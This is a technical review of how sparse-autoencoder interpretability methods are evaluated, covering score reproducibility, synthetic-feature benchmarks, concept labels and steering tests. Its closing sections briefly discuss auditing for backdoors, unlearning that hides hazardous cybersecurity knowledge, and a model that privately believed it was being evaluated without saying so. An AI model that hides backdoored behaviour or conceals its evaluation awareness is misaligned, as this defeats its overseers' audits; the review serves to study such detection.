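For the similar versions, Chanin split the variation in each of 34 metrics into differences between versions, differences between training seeds, and changes from one checkpoint to the next. Differences between versions accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven metrics. Chance would almost never produce a figure that high. Four of the seven were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the RAVEL measure of whether an edit leaves other attributes alone.

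The explanation score didn't qualify. Differences between versions accounted for 16% of its variation, which is weak evidence that the versions really differ. Training seeds accounted for 11% and checkpoints for 72%, though some of the checkpoint variation may reflect improvement during training. Still, the version with the best explanation score changed with the training seed. Even among the four very different SAEs, explanation scores differed only 1.8 times as much as they fluctuated between checkpoints, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes. The explanation score is therefore poor at distinguishing SAEs, although it gives similar results when repeated on the same SAE.

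The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44 for the very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the similar versions. In the original probing test, the rankings at $k=1$ and $k=10$ had a correlation of −0.4. Four SAEs are too few for a reliable correlation, and metrics can't agree on an order if the versions are equally good. But the reconstruction metrics ranked the four versions identically with all three seeds, so the versions did differ in at least one respect. Many papers propose changes of about this size, such as a new penalty or a modified activation function, and one run of one metric is a poor basis for judging them.

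### Repeating the comparison

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check that researchers can run before interpreting scores. The researcher repeats the scoring with several random draws, or varies another setting, and computes the ICC and the lift. A score passes if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. All four of their own scores fail when the random draws vary, with a highest ICC of 0.35. The lift threshold is lenient, because with about 240 latents, two top-ten lists can meet it while sharing less than one latent on average.

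The check is useful for selecting particular latents. It is less relevant to comparing two decompositions, because a gap between their average scores can repeat even when the ICC is close to 0. A more direct test is to score both methods on the same set of several draws and corpora and see whether the gap repeats. In the simulation data above, the average gap between the Pythia and Apertus SAEs is 0.04. When the gap is computed separately for each draw, its 95% margin of error is also about 0.04, so the gap is not quite statistically significant. Treating the two averages as independent would raise the margin to about 0.33.

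For comparisons between papers, van der Ben and colleagues suggest a minimum reporting checklist:

- the name, size and type of the corpus
- the number of activating passages and how the researcher chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the scorer, which was held fixed, and the choice of non-activating passages. Paulo and colleagues found that the scorer can change a score substantially, and Delisle and Tan found the same for hard negatives, so papers should report both settings too.

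Rescoring the same dictionary doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. To measure that, researchers have to train each method with several seeds, and Chanin considers three the minimum for separating a method's effect from the seed's. Rerunning the explanation score costs less than training. Chanin spent about $30 on language-model fees for repeated runs on four SAEs. Training took about three hours on a high-end GPU for each of the similar Matryoshka SAEs (300 million tokens) and about twelve hours for each of the four very different SAEs (1.5 billion tokens).

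## Agreement with known features

A score can be perfectly reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, researchers train SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose themselves. Because they know the features, they can measure how well each SAE recovered them. If a benchmark is valid, the SAEs that recovered the features better should also score higher on it.

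### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

In *SynthSAEBench*, each activation is a sum

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i+b,$$

where the $d_i$ are fixed directions in 768 dimensions, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero. About 34 features are active at a time. The designers gave the features several properties that probably make real ones hard to recover:

- Frequencies vary widely, from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
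- 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A child fires only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
- Weak random correlations make some features more likely to fire together.
- Directions overlap. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, which the designers estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

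The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Its target is therefore roughly the 4,096 most frequent features.

There are two measures of recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent $j$ with a different true feature $\pi(j)$, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the result:

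$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{4096}\sum_j |w_j\cdot d_{\pi(j)}|,$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's direction. The second measure, F1, tests whether a latent fires when its best-matching feature does. The two can disagree. If a latent has exactly the right direction but fires on 100 samples with the feature and 100 without it, its similarity is 1 and its F1 is only 0.67.

Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures, with an F1 of up to 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Ordinary probes on the activations averaged 0.974, so the SAEs were missing information a linear classifier could read. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. They choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the designers made the directions overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better and recovered the features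 worse.

### Benchmark scores against actual recovery

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this model, covering five architectures at seven L0 values from 15 to 45, and wrote synthetic versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tests. Some probing tasks ask whether one feature is active. Others ask about a combination, such as "feature 12 or feature 123", because a human label may not match a single feature. The rank correlations across the 35 SAEs were:

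| Benchmark score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features, $k=1$ | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, single features, $k=16$ | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations, $k=1$ | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Probing, combinations, $k=16$ | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
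| SCR, 100 latents zeroed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing does best, although Chanin's criterion is lenient because a benchmark passes if it tracks either MCC or F1. Probing scores track MCC much more closely than they track F1. A probe sets its own threshold, so a latent that fires too often isn't penalized as long as it fires more strongly when the feature is present.

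Probing accuracy also saturates. When probes used 16 latents to predict single features, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On real text, single-latent accuracies are still around 0.7 to 0.8, so saturation is less likely there.

TPP had almost no correlation with MCC at its standard setting of 10 latents. The correlation was 0.42 when the test used rare features outside the SAE's target set, where Chanin expected none.

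SCR correlates reasonably well with MCC when the test zeroes 10 latents, but the correlation is negative at 50 or more. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 true directions and the exact activations. Even with 10 latents zeroed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than this dictionary. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so the other zeroed latents represent something else. With 500 latents zeroed, the test may well remove the concept that the classifier is supposed to keep.

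The 35 SAEs differ in L0 as well as in architecture, so some of the correlations could come from L0 alone. As L0 increased, MCC rose slightly or levelled off, while F1 fell for most architectures. This might explain TPP's correlation of −0.69 with F1, since TPP scores in SAEBench were best at a high L0. A researcher who compares architectures at the same L0 needs to know whether the benchmark works among SAEs with that L0, and Chanin had only five SAEs at each value.

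### Rankings that rest on SCR and TPP

Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP. Matryoshka SAEs led on both in SAEBench, but they also led on three other measures and had the best recovery in *SynthSAEBench*'s comparison, so their overall lead doesn't depend on those two scores. However, a 30–40% advantage on SCR doesn't mean that a dictionary isolates concepts 30–40% better, and an advantage on TPP is hardly evidence that it isolates them better.

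SCR's correlation with MCC also depends on how many latents are zeroed. SAEBench zeroes 20 in its main results, and Chanin found that SCR still correlated positively with MCC at that setting. A ranking by SCR with 100 or 500 zeroed latents could be backwards. If a new architecture improves only SCR and TPP, there is little reason to think it recovers features better.

SCR and TPP scores fell as dictionaries got wider in SAEBench. But all 35 synthetic SAEs behind Chanin's correlations had the same width, so we don't know whether the two scores are valid for comparing a narrow dictionary with a wide one.

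The verdict on both scores may also be partly specific to this synthetic model. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants, in which features fired half as often, fired 1.5 times as often, or varied more in strength. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This swing is weak evidence because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation between two unrelated orderings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. Chanin nevertheless treats the swing as a serious failure.

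TPP's correlations were higher on the variants (0.65 to 0.77) than on the original model (0.18). These figures include the perfect dictionary and three deliberately damaged ones, which should be easy to rank at the top and bottom.

### A simpler model and a harsher verdict

Korznikov and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

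When the features' frequencies varied over more than four orders of magnitude, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9% each. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

The uneven frequency of features helps explain the gap between 71% and 7–9%. At the chosen frequencies, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot while ignoring most features. This is a bad result if the researcher needs the rare features, as someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour probably does.

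The test in Korznikov et al. packs so many directions into 100 dimensions that the average feature has a similarity of about 0.37 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*. This makes the test harder, though not impossible, since TopK solved the version with equal frequencies. Although Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because theirs leaves out correlations between features, the 7–9% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many features an SAE finds in a language model.

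They also ran the four architectures on the *SynthSAEBench* model. Recovery here is the average similarity between true features and their closest latents, and L0 is 20:

| Architecture | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Matryoshka comes last, although the benchmark's designers found it best on the same synthetic model. The architectures also rank in the same order on reconstruction and recovery here, whereas the designers found that good reconstruction could occur alongside poor recovery.

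Several differences could explain the conflict. *SynthSAEBench* pairs each latent with a different feature, while Korznikov and colleagues let one latent be the closest match for several. The dictionaries may have had different widths. *SynthSAEBench* also uses a modified training loss for Matryoshka SAEs that reduces the number of latents that rarely or never fire, a problem that is worst at a low L0. It doesn't test ordinary TopK, so the two studies disagree only about the other architectures. Tests against known features don't settle which architecture is best, because the answer can still depend on how researchers train the SAEs and measure recovery.

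Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artifact of their simplified setup because partly random TopK dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones on a real language model. But they also argue that such scores can't show whether an SAE has found real features. If so, the scores can't show that TopK's advantage has disappeared either.

### The missing test for explanation scores

Chanin's test, which TPP failed, can't be applied to explanation scores, the most widely used family of scores, because synthetic activations don't come with text for an explainer to read. RAVEL has a similar problem because it requires a language model to edit.

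The cruder check that Chanin ran on a real Gemma SAE, by shuffling its decoder, did cover explanation scores, with 200 latents per run:

| Dictionary | Explanation score | SCR, 10 latents zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.208 |
| Trained, with the decoder shuffled | 0.790 | −0.002 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.694 | −0.002 |

Like probing, the explanation score doesn't use the decoder, so it doesn't change. SCR falls to zero, so it can detect a ruined dictionary even though it ranks decent ones poorly. The random dictionary's 0.694 is about what a scorer would get on SAEBench's test by always answering that no passage activates the latent.

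On synthetic data, probing scores closely tracked how well SAEs recovered the known feature directions. Training fits the encoder and decoder together, so an SAE with good activations tends to have good directions too. Explanation scores might track recovery for the same reason, but we don't know. Their agreement with human judges doesn't show that they do, because a person can easily recognise a latent's pattern even if the model has no such feature.

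A language model with known internal parts, such as the Sparse Transformer, would be a useful test because it processes real text. Researchers could train many SAEs on it, score their explanations, and check whether the SAEs with higher scores had found more of the known vectors in the model's MLPs.

### Human labels as a substitute

Another option is to compare latents with concepts that people have labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). They used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each label, they looked for up to three latents that together fire on the images with that label, and measured the match with F1. They subtracted the score of an untrained SAE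 of the same size, because larger dictionaries match more labels by chance.

They also tested whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene, which gave about 5,500 pairs of images after checking. The score for the edits is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any latent for the added concept fires, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed concept. If the edits raise the first by 0.4 and lower the second by 0.3, the score is 0.7. It fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, while a popular measure of whether latents have a single meaning barely changed.

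Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries with 128 to 4,096 latents and concluded that moderate widths work best. On CLIP's bird images, the match with labels peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka. For TopK, the match kept improving up to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, most architectures responded less well to edits at the largest sizes, while Matryoshka did best at 2,048. The best width therefore depends on the architecture and the images.

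The score also depends on how common the labels are. The average bird image has 32 of the 312 attributes, so the average attribute is present in about 10% of images. Most of the SAEs had 32 latents active per image. With 256 latents, the average latent fires on 12.5% of images and could match such an attribute with an F1 of up to 0.90. With 4,096 latents, it fires on 0.8%, and even three average latents combined, with no overlap, could reach only 0.37. A wide dictionary could contain excellent latents for finer concepts, such as a particular kind of stripe, and still score badly because nobody labelled those concepts. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and detail of the labels limit their method.

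Human labels therefore test whether a dictionary matches the concepts people chose to name, at the level of detail they chose. They are still better than no external standard, and the edited images make it harder for a latent to score well by tracking something that merely co-occurs with the concept.

### Agreement with another benchmark

A weaker substitute is to validate a new score against an old one. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, propose a score that needs no language model as a judge. They wrote 5,000 pairs of stories with GPT-4.1, each pair giving opposite descriptions of the same subject, such as a powerful computer and a useless one. The contrastive score $C$ is the largest difference in any latent's average activation between the two stories. The independence score $I$ is the largest deviation of any latent from its average over the whole dataset. The final score is

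$$C+I-\alpha S,$$

where $S$ measures how densely the latents fire.

Gulko and colleagues treat SAEBench's explanation scores as ground truth. Without the penalty, their score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench's across 48 SAEs. They tried several values of $\alpha$ and kept 0.25, which raised the correlation to 0.71. Since they chose $\alpha$ and reported the agreement on the same 48 SAEs, the 0.71 is probably a little too high. They also left Matryoshka SAEs out of their comparison of architectures because they had no SAEBench scores for them.

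Tuning a score to agree with SAEBench also copies its errors. SAEBench's explanation scores tend to be higher for sparse dictionaries, and the penalty adds the same preference to CE-Bench. Wider dictionaries also score higher on both benchmarks. If SAEBench's random passages cause part of that effect, the benchmarks' agreement isn't independent evidence that wider dictionaries are more interpretable.

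Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves a lot open. Suppose SAEBench's explanation score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, a figure chosen only for illustration. The correlation between CE-Bench and true quality could then be anywhere in the range

$$0.71\times0.5\pm\sqrt{(1-0.71^2)(1-0.5^2)},$$

which runs from about −0.25 to 0.96.

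## Agreement with usefulness

People who cite a high explanation score often hope it shows more than it measures. They may hope that a person can understand the unit, that the unit causes the behavior the explanation describes, or that it helps with a task. Common tasks are detecting harmful requests and steering, which means changing what a model writes by editing its activations. A unit can have any one of these properties without the others.

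Suppose a latent fires on every passage about baseball and on nothing else. The explanation "baseball" gets a perfect detection score, and the latent would make a good filter for baseball posts. But adding the latent's direction to the activations might make the model write more dates and numbers, and no more about baseball. The latent would then be useless for steering towards baseball, despite its perfect score. SAEBench's explanation score can't detect this problem because it doesn't depend on the latent's decoder direction, as Chanin showed by shuffling a decoder.

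A unit can also have the right effect and still be a poor tool. In *Steering language model refusal with sparse autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues found refusal latents using a single prompt. Turning these latents up made the model refuse many more unsafe requests, but it also made the model worse at factual recall and reasoning, and not because it refused the benchmark questions. Conversely, the text-length latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found was useful for sorting their news articles, although it represented none of the topics.

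Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact. A neuron can therefore have a sensible description but too little influence to change the answer by itself.

### Testing an explanation by its effects

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* is the best-known warning that explanations can look good but fail causal tests. One likely reason is that the explainer was given only text that activates each neuron, so it had no direct information about how the neuron affects the output.

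One response is to describe units by their outputs, as Paulo and colleagues did for some latents and Shone and Dunlap did for neurons. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) also start from the premise that a latent's activations don't fully describe its effect on the output. They propose an output score to help researchers choose latents by their causal effect. A comparison of two methods should use the same kind of description for both.

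The quality of an input description can also rise with causal importance. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The stronger the activation, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe it. This is encouraging, but they compared strong and weak activations of the same neuron, which doesn't show that well-explained neurons matter more than badly explained ones.

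A vector's effect can also depend on its strength and on the other vectors applied with it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task alone but steer towards an unrelated task together. Ordinary latents may behave more simply, since Hewitt optimised these vectors to have several effects. Still, a researcher who tests a latent at one strength can't assume that it has the same meaning at another.

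### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAEs with other methods on steering and on detecting concepts in text. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, while a method pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept ($C$), whether it follows the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

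$$\text{steering score}=\frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F},$$

or 0 if any rating is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A weak push tends to leave the concept out, and a strong one tends to ruin the text, so researchers try several strengths on some instructions and test the best one on others.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked much better than steering with SAEs. Two supervised methods that steer with a single direction, as an SAE latent does, also did better than SAEs. Difference-in-means gets its direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and ReFT-r1 learns its direction from training examples. But linear probes and supervised steering vectors steered worse than SAEs, so the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is true of only some of the baselines.

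In concept detection, SAEs had an average AUC of 0.695 when Wu and colleagues chose latents by their automated labels, and 0.917 when they used labelled examples to choose them. The dictionaries therefore often contained a good detector that was missed when latents were chosen by automated label. The better detectors didn't steer any better, though, so a unit that is useful for detecting a concept may be a poor choice for steering a model towards it.

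Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated labels for the SAEs' poor results. If a latent responds to baseball statistics but its label is "numbers", the judge checks for numbers and gives the latent a low score. The same label doesn't hurt a supervised method, which is trained on texts about numbers. AxBench therefore tests the SAE and its labels together, much as an explanation score tests the unit and the explainer together.

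Prompting is also an unusual baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, note that the comparison can seem unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants text about baseball, for whom prompting is the obvious choice, but it matters more if the test is meant to show whether a direction represents baseball.

### Do SAEs with better explanations steer better?

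AxBench compares SAEs with other tools, but it doesn't show whether an SAE with a higher explanation score is better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025) tested this with 90 SAEs, which covered three language models, five architectures (BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK) and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on activations from a middle layer over about 500 million tokens.

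The study took 100 random latents from each SAE and averaged their SAEBench explanation scores. It then steered with the same latents by adding a multiple of each latent's direction to the activations:

$$x^{\text{steer}}=x+\alpha\, m_f v_f.$$

Here $v_f$ is the direction of latent $f$, $m_f$ is a typical scale such as the latent's maximum activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. For each latent, the study tried six factors on five instructions, kept the best, and then scored that factor on five other instructions using AxBench's steering score.

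Kendall's rank correlation ($\tau$) between the SAEs' explanation scores and their steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The coefficient measures how often two rankings put a pair in the same order. Without ties, the share of pairs on which they agree is $(1+\tau)/2$, so the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

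The agreement depended on L0:

| SAEs compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 65% |
| L0 about 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| L0 about 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| L0 about 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| L0 about 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| L0 about 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| L0 about 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Explanation scores predicted steering performance fairly well at an L0 of 50, which is in the range researchers normally use. However, each L0 group has only 15 SAEs, and only the result at 50 is statistically significant. The correlation also varied by architecture, and was positive for four of the five but −0.20 for Gated SAEs.

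These figures only partly show whether explanation scores can help a researcher choose a method. The 15 SAEs at each L0 come from five architectures on three language models, so 75 of the 105 pairs compare SAEs on different language models. If one model is easier both to explain and to steer, the two scores will agree on those pairs even if explanation scores don't show which architecture is better on either model. Within each language model, the correlations are 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, but these groups mix L0 values. The study doesn't report how well the scores agree when both the model and L0 are fixed.

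The explanations could also create some of the correlation, because the steering concepts appear to come from the same automated descriptions that the explanation score tests. If the explainer misdescribes a latent, the scorer will do badly in the detection test, and the steering judge will look for the wrong concept. But both scores are noisy averages over 100 latents, and noise usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. We can't tell which effect is larger.

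### Selecting latents for their effects

The 2025 study then asked whether the weak correlation arose because most latents are poor for steering. It amplified each latent tenfold after a neutral phrase, "From my experience,", and measured the change in the probability of the model's most likely next token:

$$\Delta C=\ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}.$$

If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is about −1.1. The study kept latents with large changes in either direction, because these clearly affect the output. It compared this rule, which it calls Δ Token Confidence, with the output score from Arad and colleagues:

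| Steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Without selection, the average score is very low, at 0.15. One answer in ten scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring 0 would give the same average. Either selection rule raises the scores a great deal, so a random sample of latents badly understates how well an SAE can steer.

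The new rule's advantage over the output score is less certain. The study reports an average improvement of 52.5%, but the averages in its table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. The larger figure might come from averaging percentages over individual SAEs, which gives a lot of weight to those with very low scores. The study also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE, some with only a few latents, and kept the one that steered best, so part of the improvement is probably luck.

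The claim that the correlation with explanation scores disappears after selection rests on a reported figure of −0.069, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.07. But this figure is the correlation between an SAE's original explanation score and its percentage gain from selection, not between that score and how well the selected latents steer. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and another's from 0.10 to 0.25. The second has the larger percentage gain, 150% against 100%, but the first still steers better.

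A near-zero correlation with the gain may even mean that the original association survived. Let $E$ be the explanation score, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ the steering scores before and after selection. Since $\ln(S_1/S_0)=\ln S_1-\ln S_0$,

$$\text{Cov}\Big(E,\ln\frac{S_1}{S_0}\Big)=\text{Cov}(E,\ln S_1)-\text{Cov}(E,\ln S_0).$$

If the left side is about zero, the two covariances on the right are about equal, so explanation scores would track steering about as much after selection as before. This argument is rough because rank correlations don't follow the identity exactly. But the reported data don't support the claim that interpretability stops mattering among the best steering latents. Testing that claim would require correlating $E$ with $S_1$, preferably using explanation scores for the selected latents alone.

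### Better labels for the same dictionaries

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench by labelling the latents differently. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, so better results didn't require better dictionaries. Their labels came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the latent was active on more than a certain share of its tokens.

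They scored each match with a version of F1 that makes tags of different frequency comparable:

$$F_1^c=\frac{2TP}{2TP+w\,FP+FN}, \qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share, set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10. A latent that fires on 80 of 100 tagged posts and on 20 untagged posts has an ordinary F1 of 0.80, but its calibrated score is only about 0.42. The rule therefore strongly favors latents that rarely fire on untagged posts. A detection test with random negatives does not ensure that a latent is this selective.

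Jørgensen and Hansen discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. These latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Prompting worked better. When they left out the output score and relied on the match with the tags, the labels also predicted surprisingly well what a latent would make the model write. This is some evidence that an accurate, precise description of a latent's inputs helps predict its effects.

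The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's results from AxBench, whose concepts were fixed in advance, while their own pipeline picked the concepts that the SAE represented best. Their result shows that an SAE can steer well towards some concepts, but not that it can steer towards any concept a user might request. The method also needs labelled posts, which removes some of the appeal of a dictionary trained without labels.

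Another study found that SAEs with high and low L0 could both be used for steering, and presents this as a contrast with the 2025 study of 90 SAEs. The two results are compatible, because the 2025 study found that explanation scores predict steering best at a low L0, which doesn't imply that SAEs with a high L0 can't be used for steering.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, with an interest in prompts that differ from the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. SAEs might have been expected to help with such prompts, because latents learned without labels can't pick up the peculiarities of a labelled training set. Partly because of this result and partly because of parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE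 research a lower priority.

This is strong evidence against choosing an SAE for that task when labelled prompts are available. It is weaker evidence about explanation scores, because two decompositions could both perform worse than a linear probe, and the one with the higher explanation score could still be more useful than the other.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A comparison by task can also include neurons, which need no extra training. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested them in open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and what they add to the output according to the J-lens.

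The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The vectors that neurons add to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Neurons therefore come closer to replacing trained tools in steering than in detection.

Comparing this result with AxBench's would not fairly show that neurons steer better than SAE latents, because Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using information about both their inputs and their outputs, while AxBench mostly relied on automated labels for SAEs. Both replies to AxBench suggest that SAEs steer much better when their latents are chosen carefully. A fair test would let the same agent choose neurons and latents, with the same information about each and the same number of attempts.

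Neurons may have a more specific advantage in studying fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but keeps its place in the model, so the auditor knows which neurons to compare. A dictionary trained on the original model might fit the fine-tuned one less well, and a newly trained dictionary would have different latents.

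### Should tasks decide which method is better?

The case for evaluating methods on tasks is partly a response to years of promising results that didn't last. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the team that ran the sparse probing study, describes repeatedly finding an apparent advantage for SAEs that disappeared after a serious search for a strong baseline. It argues for judging progress by downstream applications. A task's result doesn't depend on whether an explainer can write a neat sentence, and a new method has to compete with simple alternatives. If a dictionary has excellent explanations but never helps with a task, it is reasonable to question whether the explanations are useful.

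The opposing argument is that in most such tasks, someone has already named the concept and collected examples of it, which a supervised method needs. Researchers want unsupervised decompositions partly because they don't know what a model has learned. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives deception as an example. If we know few or no prompts that make a model reveal its deception, we can't build the pairs of examples that a supervised steering vector requires. A probe's better score on known harmful prompts is little evidence of which tool would find such deception.

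But an SAE may still fail when there are no labels. According to the same post, the dictionary may not contain the relevant feature, and SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds don't learn the same features. It is also easy to claim that a method could find something nobody has labelled, even if it finds nothing, so discovery needs to be tested separately.

Researchers can build such a test around a behaviour that they know about but the investigator doesn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to evaluate a method that translates activations directly into text. One language model describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating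 a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The team corroborated these findings with independent methods.

This method doesn't divide activations into units, so its success isn't evidence in favour of SAEs, transcoders or neurons. It does show that task performance and unsupervised discovery can be compatible standards. To compare two decompositions, a researcher could give the same agent each in turn, allow the same number of queries, and count the hidden behaviours it finds and the false alarms it raises. The planted behaviours would have to vary, because a dictionary might be good at exposing backdoors but poor at exposing deception. Planted behaviours might also be easier to find than those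 a model learns by accident.
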